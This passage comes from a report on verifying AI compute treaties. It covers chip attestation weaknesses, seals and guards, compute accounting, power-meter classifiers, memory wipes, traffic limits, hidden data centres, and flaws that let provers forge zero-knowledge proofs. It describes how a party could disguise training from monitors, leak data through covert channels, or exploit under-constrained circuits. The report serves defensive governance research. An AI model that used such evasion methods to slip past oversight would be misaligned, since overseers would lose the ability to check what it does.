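Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for cloud computing. The provider guards its buildings, depends on its customers' trust, and has little to gain from attacking their machines. The most likely physical attacker is a dishonest employee, who has limited time and may be caught on camera.

Under a treaty, the attacker may be the chips' owner, which employs the guards and controls the cameras. It can buy identical servers, practise the attack on them for months out of inspectors' sight, and use it on declared machines only once it works reliably. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's threat model also excludes opening the chip package, partly because the attempt would probably destroy the chip. The risk of losing a chip would deter a government with 100,000 GPUs less than a thief with one.

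An attack that only reads secrets threatens the truth of the developer's claims as well as its privacy, because the signing key is itself a secret. A chip's owner who has read the key can sign false reports. Revoking the key doesn't help until somebody discovers the theft, and the owner has no reason to disclose it.

Baker and colleagues describe the broader history of hardware security features as "mixed at best", with individual researchers on small budgets defeating leading companies' products in several cases. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. People trying to help presumably found many of these, so the high count is partly a sign of scrutiny. Companies can fix some vulnerabilities in firmware, but nobody can repair flaws in the hardware itself after manufacturing.

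### Registering keys and sealing machines

The cheapest remedy is to bind keys to sites that someone has inspected. Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the machine that produced it is physically protected, and says owners can help by identifying their platform certificates. Under a treaty, inspectors could compile a list of keys themselves. They would visit a data centre, disconnect each server from the network so that it can't forward a challenge to another machine, and record the key it uses to answer. The verifier would then accept only those keys.

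A list also limits the damage from a stolen key. If the verifier accepts reports from any certified machine, one stolen key may be enough to produce many false reports. With a list, the owner has to attack every server whose work it wants to misreport, which is up to 1,250 servers for 10,000 GPUs with eight to a server. Inspectors can return and test a random sample of the machines to see whether they are still there.

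The verifier needs to know that nobody has opened the machines between visits. An enclosure can be tamper-proof, which means it prevents interference, or tamper-evident, which means interference leaves traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for a treaty, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. That seems right if a state caught with a broken seal would face serious consequences. Baker and colleagues likewise require security features that are at least tamper-evident, together with random inspections.

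*A system overview* treats seals and PUFs as useful extra layers, but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment. Guards would make the physical attacks of 2025 much harder, and are probably the most direct answer to the vendors' exclusions. Relying on them also makes the scheme less purely cryptographic, because the signature can then be trusted only as far as the guards can be.

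### Purpose-built guarantee processors

A more ambitious remedy is to add hardware designed for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- Thousands of small blocks spread across the AI chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. When the allowance runs out, the block stops part of the chip until it receives a new signed licence. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, this would take at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Many blocks give redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip.
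- A FlexHEG, whose guarantee processor monitors all the instructions and data that enter or leave the enclosed AI chip. Engineers can protect one processor more easily than thousands of blocks, but an attacker then has to defeat only one. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- The performance counters that GPUs already have, which record operations and data traffic. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

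Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tools disable GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. A metering scheme would therefore need another way to read the existing counters without exposing what the developer wants to hide.

Licences could also limit the use of undeclared GPUs, at least those built with the feature, because a hidden cluster would run out of allowance. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. They also describe a version in which the verifier sees each licence request but can't refuse it.

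None of this hardware is close to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one review that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and another that estimated leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and the chips would take 4 more years to become widespread. Retrofitting existing chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, might shorten the wait. Replacing them would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, about the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

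Someone also has to manufacture the guarantee processor, so the verifier again needs to check that the silicon matches its design. Open designs would help, and the FlexHEG proposal recommends using existing open-source ones for the root of trust. The verifier could then scan the circuits of randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem and give no date for a solution. The comparison should be easier for a small guarantee processor than for a GPU, but the hidden change described earlier left the layout intact and might pass such a scan.

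### Can rivals do without a shared chip?

*A system overview* recommends that researchers give a very low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. Its main evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where it says researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides of a treaty could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. It takes years even to harden a chip's supply chain enough for one country's own security agencies to trust it.

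Its alternative is for each side to bring its own device. A fibre splitter, essentially two strands of glass fused together, copies the same data to both devices. Each device does the calculation, and no result leaves the room unless both agree. Inspectors from either side can examine the splitter because it contains no logic. Neither side has to trust the other's chip, although each still has to trust its own.

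Large calculations, such as replaying a training step, need GPUs that are too complex for anyone to vouch for. The draft's solution is to put a small trusted device in charge of an untrusted GPU. The device gives the GPU the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, then checks the GPU's output against that result itself. This prevents a GPU with a backdoor from simply returning the claimed result. The prover could still cheat if it managed to hide the result in the inputs, so it is safer for the verifier to choose a GPU from a maker with no ties to the prover.

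If the two devices disagree, the parties must find out whether one is faulty or rigged. A rigged device can also leak one bit to its owner each time it disagrees, so the parties need to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

The case against shared chips is strong but doesn't make attestation worthless. Baker and colleagues call the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved, but they still think that existing features might be good enough and that better ones may be feasible in the longer term. The draft argues that a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid every layer of detection every time, so even an imperfect layer makes cheating somewhat riskier.

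A national regulator that trusts NVIDIA and can send inspectors could probably verify a good deal with registered keys and today's GPUs. Two rival states would also need guards, who can't detect a backdoor that was already in the chip when it arrived. Because of that risk, each side would still want a second device that the other side's suppliers never touched.

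## Looking for computation that nobody declared

Proofs of ten training runs give a verifier no evidence about an eleventh that the developer left out.

Nuclear inspectors know this problem as the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state reported it, in the reported amounts, and complete if the state has no other material. Until the early 1990s, the agency mostly checked correctness. Iraq's declared material passed these checks, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Where a state has not accepted it, the agency still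 concludes only that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use.

### Counting chips and subtracting known work

Compute accounting is an attempt to track chips the way nuclear accountants track uranium. The verifier counts the chips, estimates how much they could have computed in a given period, subtracts the declared work that proofs or replays have confirmed, and examines what is left.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and that they achieve 40% of this speed in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so their capacity is

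100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

If 5% of this capacity remains unexplained, that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. The verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the capacity to bring the unexplained amount below the threshold.

Small errors in the inputs matter just as much. If the chips achieve 42% of their top speed instead of 40%, they perform another 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year. That is also how much computation 5,000 uncounted chips would perform in a year, or the whole cluster would perform in 18 days of training a forbidden model while its owner reports repairs.

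Utilisation is the hardest figure to pin down. Chips lose much of their speed waiting for memory or for each other, and the verifier needs some reason to believe that the unused capacity isn't doing other work. Text generation often uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Cryptography could help a little, because a developer could fill the gaps with dummy calculations and prove those too, leaving almost no capacity for anything else. But the proofs would have to show that the work ran on those chips in that period, and nobody has shown that dummy calculations can fill 99% of the capacity without badly slowing the real work.

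Sampling adds uncertainty. A verifier who checks 300 random pieces of declared work and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that at most 0.99% of it is false, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. In the example, 0.99% is still more than 10^25 FLOP. With 3,000 checks, the bound falls to 0.1%, or about 10^24 FLOP, provided that each job's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

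*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three conditions, any one of which would convince its author that such checks could substantially slow training:

- The verifier can account for more than 95% of computation.
- The prover's machines have their memory wiped every few minutes.
- Replaying outputs reduces the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%.

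The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. The 95% figure makes sense if the aim is to slow down a cheater, since a run on 5% of the chips takes twenty times as long as a run on all of them. But 95% isn't enough to enforce a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP, as the example shows.

### Power meters and other sensors

A verifier can also look for signs of training from outside the chips. Training repeats the same cycle at every step, so its power draw tends to rise and fall at a steady rate. In inference, the mix of requests changes constantly and the fluctuations spread over many frequencies. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models both patterns. In the model, inference produces more fluctuation than training in the relevant frequency band, but its peaks stand out only about a tenth as much. These loads are simulated, and a real building would add noise.

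A developer who expects a power meter will try to disguise its training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a classifier against four disguises: splitting up the weight update, slowing the chips down, mixing in decoy inference, and mixing decoys into low-rank fine-tuning. The classifier recognised 94 to 100% of undisguised training. The paper also measures how much each disguise slows training, which is useful to a negotiator because a disguise that made training 20 times slower would serve the verifier almost as well as detection.

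MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes another classifier, which relies on a GPU's memory use and power consumption. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.) The GPU's owner may be able to falsify these figures if the GPU itself reports them, so a treaty would need meters outside the chip. Even accurate meters may not be enough. The non-expert who suggested proving one token in a billion had an AI model write a training program whose power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. Every multiplication was part of a real gradient calculation. The network was small and ran on one GPU, but the experiment suggests that a determined developer has a lot of control over a GPU's power draw.

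*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge. Sensors are cheap and reveal few secrets, so they work well as alarms, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no training took place.

### The low-trust design of June 2026

*A system overview*, a working paper that Naci Cankaya of MIRI published on 23 June 2026, takes a different approach. Cankaya considers total FLOP too coarse a measure to expose covert development. Instead of estimating what the chips did, he wants to control everything that enters or leaves them. Inspectors enclose a group of servers so that data can pass only through monitored cables. Undeclared work could still run inside, but its results would have no way out that the verifier couldn't check. For inference, a group might have a few hundred chips. The design works as follows:

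1. A fibre splitter copies the traffic to a network tap, which hashes it in fixed groups of packets. The tap runs no software and doesn't interpret the traffic.
2. The hashes leave through a gateway that the prover controls. It converts the light into electrical signals and back, so a rigged tap can't hide messages in the light. The prover recalculates every hash from its own copy of the traffic, and the verifier's device checks that the gateway changed nothing.
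3. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which job.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover sends the matching traffic, with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work, to an evaluation room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three machines from separate supply chains compare the traffic with the hashes, replay the computation and check it against the rules. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

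The table separates the cryptography in this design from the physical measures.

| Task | Cryptography | Physical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing later changes to the record | Hashes of all traffic | Splitters, inspected cabling |
| Stopping the tap from leaking secrets | The prover recalculates each hash | The gateway, one-way links |
| Checking a sample | Comparison with the hashes | An air gap, three separate machines, guards |
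| Stopping traffic from bypassing the tap | None | Enclosures, radio and sound sensors, jammers, power-line filters |
| Stopping someone from swapping the devices | Signatures, as an extra layer | Cameras, guards, random inspections |

The fourth row is the most important for undeclared work. If a developer can run a hidden cable or radio link out of the enclosure, the hashes will miss whatever passes over it, though they will still accurately record everything else. Cankaya doesn't expect to stop every leak, but he thinks reducing hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

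How much that matters depends on the violation. At one kilobit per second, a developer would need about 250 years to smuggle out a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens per second, which is enough for one person to read a forbidden model's answers in real time.

The design also suits inference better than training. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, so the enclosure would have to contain the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample its fast internal network. Even outside training, ordinary traffic includes logins, file transfers and maintenance work. Cankaya lists whether a developer could make all of it reproducible as an open question. He wants the system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware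 costs. The paper is a draft on which he invites corrections, and nobody has yet tested the complete system.

Cankaya also calculates what today's zero-knowledge proofs, his second choice after replay, could do. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 of them, using zkLLM's published speed for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false, but almost five million a day could still be false. For a model 100 times larger, he assumes that each proof takes only ten times as long. This assumption extends a trend from much smaller models and may be too optimistic.

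### Wiping the machines

Each training step builds on the last, so a covert run loses its progress if a verifier can have all data on the machines erased and only approved weights reloaded.

To check a wipe, the verifier has the prover fill the machine's memory with numbers, leaving no room for anything else, then asks for the numbers at random places. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports a test of a version of this by Amodo Design, an engineering company. The machine calculates the numbers itself from a short seed. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so recovering a discarded number takes many hashes. The company assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. A cheat would have to calculate at least 65,536, so a machine that answers on time must have stored the number.

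The company ran the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all the addressable space on an attached drive. It then measured the speed of hashing on a server processor and an H200 GPU, and scaled the results up to one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system:

| What the prover wipes | Estimated time for one tray |
|---|---|
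| Working memory only | 43 minutes |
| Working memory and 15 terabytes of drives | Over 24 hours |

These figures replace earlier ones that left out part of the security requirement. The drives take so long because they can't sustain their advertised speed. One drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed down after about 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes per second over the whole terabyte. All the connected machines also have to wipe their memory at the same time, or the prover could move its data from one to the next and back.

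Moving the drives out of the monitored units would avoid most of the delay, and samdorey lists this among the options to investigate. A 43-minute daily wipe would then take about 3% of the machines' time. Between wipes, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform at most about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, so a daily wipe might be enough if nothing leaks. Requiring a wipe every few minutes makes more sense if the prover can smuggle out a compressed record of its progress and reload it afterwards.

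Flash drives also contain spare capacity that a computer can't normally address, and a prover could perhaps hide data there by reprogramming the drive. Cankaya's draft doesn't resolve this risk. It treats timed memory checks as an optional addition to the taps, partly because a machine might fetch the answer from another machine nearby. Local memory responds in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds and another server in 1 to 2, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure this difference over a data-centre network.

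### Limits that inference can meet and training can't

A simpler measure is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, each group of 72 GPUs can send and receive at most 125 megabytes per second. Answering text requests takes no more than about 6 megabytes per second, and image-heavy work takes perhaps 60. But a training run has to combine updates from many groups. For a model with 60 trillion weights, sending one update at one byte per weight would take more than five days at that limit.

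Lucid, which sells verification products, estimates that its limit would make training a model of this size at least 350 times slower. The estimate comes from an analysis written by an AI model, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tried to attack it. Lucid also concedes that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models, and a rough calculation suggests that it may be much weaker. The developers of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If that worked for a model with a trillion weights, which could fit in one of Lucid's groups during training, each update would take under four minutes to send. Thirty steps of ten seconds each take five minutes, so the limit would hardly slow the run. It is unknown whether such compression works at that size, and Covenant-72B had only 20 groups of machines to coordinate.

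*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes limiting the work behind each output as well as the traffic. In inference, a fixed model takes a short input, performs a modest amount of computation and returns a short output. A data centre's work is "compartmentalised" if the prover can divide all its traffic into pieces with a short input and a short output, and a verifier can reproduce each output from the fixed model and that piece's input within a set amount of compute.

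An input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Suppose the limit is near that size and a developer wants to train on a trillion tokens, which is little by current standards:

- If the developer presents the run as a single piece, the input is about a million times too large, and so is the amount of compute.
- If the developer presents each training step separately, the tokens may fit. But the fixed model doesn't include the changes made by earlier steps, so each piece also needs the current weights and the training program's other stored values. For a very large model these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the limit.

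The verifier needs to know only the sizes of the pieces and whether the outputs match, so it doesn't have to read the program or decide what counts as training. The prover can keep the replay on its own hardware. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass, even one using an algorithm designed to do so. The large margins make this plausible. They shrink for small changes to an existing model, because the weights added by low-rank fine-tuning can be as small as a few megabytes. The check also relies on the taps capturing all the traffic.

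### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

Cryptographers and physicists have faced a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. An inspector needs to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its owner wants to keep the design secret. Older systems such as CIVET and TRIS, which Cankaya cites as precedents for his evaluation room, measure the object's radiation and show the inspector only whether it passes. Both sides have to trust the electronics that hold the secret measurement.

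Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for instance from a deployed missile. The owner presents another object and claims that it is identical.
2. The owner secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Where the warhead would let 300 neutrons through to be counted, the owner creates 700 bubbles in advance.
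3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.
4. A source fires neutrons through both objects. If each is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspector sees a blank image.

A fake that let 400 neutrons through would produce 1,100 bubbles. Random variation is about √1,000, or 32, so the inspector would notice the difference. The owner could hide it by starting one set at 600 bubbles, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead and count 900. The inspector can't learn anything about the design from the random variation either, because the total varies in the same way whether it comes from 300 and 700 or from 400 and 600.

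The inspector's random choice works like the coin flip in the number game described earlier. But the number game needs no equipment, because its claim is about a number. Checking a claim about a warhead requires measuring neutrons that have passed through it, and the protocol's designers had to find a measurement that would reveal nothing else about the warhead. For a claim about a data centre, a network tap provides the corresponding measurement.

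The protocol also tests only the warheads that the owner brings to the inspection, so it cannot detect any kept in a secret bunker.

### Sites that nobody has found

A data centre outside the agreement has no taps, guards or declared work to sample. One reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* (2026), the forum version of Cankaya's draft, points out in a comment that heavy restrictions on monitored machines would push both innocent and forbidden work onto unmonitored ones.

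The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that states could keep unmonitored computing down to 0.1% of the world's total. If the world had ten million H100-class chips, that would be 10,000 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. With their servers and cooling, they would draw perhaps 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also warns that newer training methods could let developers spread a frontier run across many small sites so that none has to register.

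A hidden site could also use declared data centres for part of its training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes large numbers of practice answers, and the developer then updates its weights according to how good the answers were. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, so it could pass the checks in a monitored data centre while a much smaller hidden cluster calculated the updates. The monitored machines would need the new weights from time to time, which is a reason to limit incoming traffic and to check which models the machines load.

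The evidence proposed for finding hidden sites is mostly not technical. Chip makers' sales records can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Intelligence agencies can look for unusual construction, electricity use and purchases, and can intercept communications. Domestic authorities can use search warrants. Whistleblowers may be the best source on a site that looks like a warehouse, since somebody has to build it, maintain it and write its training code. They face the greatest risk in states where outside evidence is hardest to get, so an agreement would need to give them a safe way to report and somewhere to go afterwards.

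Such evidence can mislead in both directions. Before 1991, foreign governments underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2003, the United States and Britain went to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Cankaya cites the second failure as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, and recommends that the parties agree in advance how to investigate suspicions.

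## Errors in proof systems and their code

A soundness theorem applies only to the constraints as the programmer wrote them. If the constraints don't express the intended program, a dishonest prover may be able to prove something false without breaking any cryptography.

### A missing constraint

Suppose a program takes the square root of 4, which is 2, and multiplies it by 3 to get 6. Proof systems can't calculate square roots directly, so the programmer lets the prover supply a root x and adds the constraint x · x = 4. But −2 satisfies this too. In arithmetic that wraps around at 23, −2 is the same as 21, and 21 × 21 = 441 leaves a remainder of 4. A dishonest prover can therefore use 21 and prove that the answer is 17. Also requiring x to lie between 0 and 11 would prevent this. Specialists call a circuit (a complete set of constraints) under-constrained if it lacks a condition it needs.

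Ordinary tests rarely reveal such an error because they run the program honestly, so the prover supplies 2 and the test passes. An accepted proof doesn't reveal it either, because it shows only that some values satisfy the constraints and hides which ones. In a larger program with private inputs, a false answer can look as plausible as a true one, so the verifier may have no reason to suspect it.

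The cryptocurrency Zcash had an error of this kind that many leading cryptographers had missed since May 2022. Its Orchard pool hides the amounts that people transfer, and relies on zero-knowledge proofs to stop them from creating money. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby found the error on 29 May 2026 with the help of an AI model released the day before. The circuit accepted false inputs to one multiplication, which let him create unlimited counterfeit coins on a local test network. Wilcox and colleagues think that nobody exploited the error, but they say cryptography alone can't settle the question, because Orchard would hide any evidence. A Zcash developer quoted in Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) called the error "a flaw in the handwritten rules, not in the underlying cryptography".

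Counting coins as they leave Zcash's pool may still show how much money is in it. A treaty verifier who had accepted doubtful proofs for four years would have only the rough totals from compute accounting.

### How common such errors are

The largest survey, *SoK* by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), collects 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a common type of short, non-interactive proof. The reports date from 2018 to 2024 and come from security audits, public disclosures and lists of known bugs.

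| Location of the error | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 99 |
| Code of the proof system itself | 23 |
| Software that uses the proofs | 13 |
| Compilers that translate programs into constraints | 6 |

Of the 99 circuit errors, 95 left the circuit under-constrained. Across all four groups, 124 of the 141 vulnerabilities (88%) threatened soundness, while only three could leak private data.

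The survey counts errors that people found and published, so it can't show how likely a particular system is to be flawed. Many of the reports came without a working exploit. Still, 75 of the 107 audit reports that Chaliasos and colleagues examined described vulnerabilities specific to SNARKs. As of 2024, they knew of no malicious attack that had used one. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent exploit that took about $2.1 million from a system called Aztec Connect.

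A programmer can also write a correct program and still get a faulty circuit. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method that feeds false witnesses to the constraints produced by compilers and standard libraries. Most of the errors it exposed were missing constraints. Two of the errors were in library routines for elliptic curves, which many programmers would use without checking.

### When the prover generates the questions

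In the number game described earlier, soundness depends on coin flips that the prover can't predict. Most deployed systems have no live verifier to flip coins. Instead, the prover calculates the verifier's questions itself by hashing its own messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The usual security argument treats the hash function as if its outputs were random.

The hash has to cover everything that matters, including the statement being proved. If it leaves out the statement, a prover can calculate the questions first and then choose a false statement that fits them. Chaliasos and colleagues mention a family of these hashing errors, called "Frozen Heart", which affected standard implementations of Plonk, a popular proof system. The original research papers had described the method incompletely.

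In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a problem that careful hashing doesn't fix in a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer with sumchecks. Whatever hash function the system uses, they can construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. Roughly, the circuit computes the hash function itself, so the prover can arrange for false values to pass the questions generated from it. They can also rewrite any circuit so that it still computes the same function but allows a proof of whatever output the attacker wants. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols designed to fail, whereas people use this one in practice.

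Experts disagree about how much this matters. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situations "highly contrived" and predicts no practical attacks. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) expresses more concern that idealised hash functions can give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

Whether the attack matters for a treaty depends on who writes the circuit. Kaizen, which proved training steps for an image network, uses a GKR-style proof, but the attack needs a specially written circuit, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge Kaizen's proofs. A government that wrote its own circuit would have a motive to plant a weakness. If a design with a private training specification, like the one by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, used a GKR-based proof, the auditor would have trouble finding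 out whether the specification contained such a weakness.

A treaty could also avoid the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Cryptocurrencies need proofs that thousands of strangers can check at any time, but a treaty has a known verifier that can stay online and send its own random questions. Other states would have to trust that this verifier hadn't told the prover the questions in advance. To reduce the risk of such collusion, each state could contribute random numbers. The verifier would combine them to choose each question after the prover had committed to its answer to the previous one.

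### Errors particular to machine learning

Most proof systems for AI work on a rounded copy of the model. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which multiplies each number by a power of two and rounds the result down to an integer. Suppose the factor is 16, and a model gives the response "answer" a score of 0.36 and "refuse" a score of 0.32. The deployed model answers. In the copy, both scores become 5, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties, and a valid proof may show that the model refuses. Real systems use larger factors, which make the rounding errors smaller, but small errors can still add up over many layers. Running both versions on the same inputs would show how often they disagree. The floating-point proofs described earlier would avoid the problem.

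Rounded models also need a great many checks. After a multiplication, for instance, the program usually has to divide by a constant to bring the result back to the right scale. To divide 17 by 5, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r. One constraint requires that 17 = 5q + r, and another keeps r between 0 and 4, so q must be 3. Without the limit on r, the prover could choose any quotient, such as q = 1,000 with r = −4,983. If that limit were missing throughout a model, the prover could probably prove almost any output.

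Checks like these slow the prover down, so developers have a reason to remove those that look unnecessary. Some are, but it is easy to remove too many. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either limit can be removed on its own, because it follows from the equation and the other limit. But if a developer removes both, x = 15 and y = 18 also pass in arithmetic that wraps around at 23, because their sum, 33, becomes 10.

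Xue and colleagues built a tool that avoids this mistake by recording which constraints each conclusion depends on. It removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still imply it, and it rejects circular arguments like the one above. They tested it on circuits from ezkl and zkml, two programs that convert trained models into circuits. On average, it removed 25.5% of the constraints and reduced proving time by 33.4%. The largest reduction in proving time was 72.8%.

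This is a much safer way to speed up a proof than removing checks by hand, but the tool guarantees only that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would have rejected, so any check missing from the original will still be missing. The circuits were also for running finished models, not training them. For a treaty that relies on random samples, the saving may not be worth any added risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for a $100 million run would cost $326,000, so a one-third reduction would save about $109,000.

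### How good the defences are

Automated tools can find some missing constraints, for example by searching for two different results that satisfy the constraints for the same inputs. In an example from *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), the inputs 3 and 1 should give 4, but a faulty circuit also accepts 7. This search can't detect an error when the circuit accepts only one result for given inputs and that result is wrong.

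Kolozyan and colleagues tested six tools on 70 real vulnerabilities in Circom, a widely used language for writing circuits. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 (45.7%). On complete projects, they found only 11 of 56 (19.6%). They often crashed or ran out of time, and they found none of the six errors in the basic design of a circuit. Each run was limited to ten minutes, so a treaty verifier with more time and computing power might do somewhat better. But the tools are for Circom, and ezkl and zkml produce circuits in a different format.

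Formal verification aims to prove that a circuit has no such errors. Researchers describe the circuit and the intended computation in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then prove that every witness the circuit accepts corresponds to a correct computation. Much of this work concerns zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which can prove the execution of any ordinary program with one fixed circuit. An error in that circuit could affect every program that relies on it, but verifying the circuit would also benefit many users. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, nobody has yet verified a complete zkVM. Most existing formal proofs cover only the constraints for individual instructions and leave out much of the code that generates and checks the final proof.

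A correct formal proof may still be about the wrong circuit. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026) describes an audit after the Zcash discovery that included a formal proof for the repaired Orchard circuit. The auditors translated the circuit into the proof assistant's language by hand, with AI help, and had no mechanical way to confirm that the translation matched the real code. It differed in one place. A hashing routine in the library lets a prover falsify the result for an empty message, but the AI-generated version required every message to contain something, so the proof succeeded and concealed the flaw. This did no harm in Orchard, which never hashes empty messages. zkSecurity still considers it very likely that the process would have exposed any serious flaw in Orchard, and is working on a mechanical link to the code.

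The same audit excluded the library's SHA-256 circuit, which has known and serious soundness flaws. A treaty system that used this circuit to check commitments would have the same flaws.

Human review remains the main defence. In Kolozyan and colleagues' survey of 48 people, 79% of developers and 83% of auditors said they reviewed code manually. Orchard shows that experts can miss an error for years, and that a determined search with good AI tools can find one quickly. Bounties encourage outsiders to report errors, but they are unlikely to persuade an intelligence service that discovers how to forge treaty proofs, because it has a strong reason to keep the method secret.

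Another defence is to use two independent proof systems and accept a claim only if both agree. If each had a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, both would be flawed in only 1% of cases. In practice, the chance may be higher because two teams may misread the same specification or use the same faulty library. A useful alternative is to replay a few training steps on a neutral cluster. The cluster calculates the values itself, so a prover can't exploit a missing constraint, but the replay exposes the weights to the cluster.

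### What a treaty verifier should demand

A verifier should ask for evidence about the exact system it will use:

- The parties agree on the relation in writing, and each compiles the circuit from the same source code. They should all get the same verifying key, the data against which the verifier checks proofs. This may be difficult if a developer wants to hide its model's architecture.
- A formal proof covers that version of the circuit, with a mechanical link to the code and a list of everything it assumes. The parties repeat the proof after every change.
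- Teams from both sides try to forge proofs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) sets a good standard for success, which is that the unmodified verifier accepts a complete proof made from a false witness.
- A second proof system or a replay checks at least some of the same claims.

The agreement also needs a procedure for errors discovered later. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026), Zcash's developers first disabled Orchard, because an immediate repair would have shown attackers where the flaw was. They then replaced the verifying key, and Orchard was working again after about a day. The agreement could suspend new proofs in the same way.

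Old proofs are harder to repair, so provers should have to keep their training records, or enough data to regenerate them. After the parties correct a circuit, the prover can repeat its earlier proofs with the new version. A prover that had exploited the flaw would struggle to do this, because its old commitments would still bind it to the false values. If a prover claimed to have lost the records, the verifier would have to treat the earlier proofs as failed.

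## What verifiable electronic voting shows about cryptography in use

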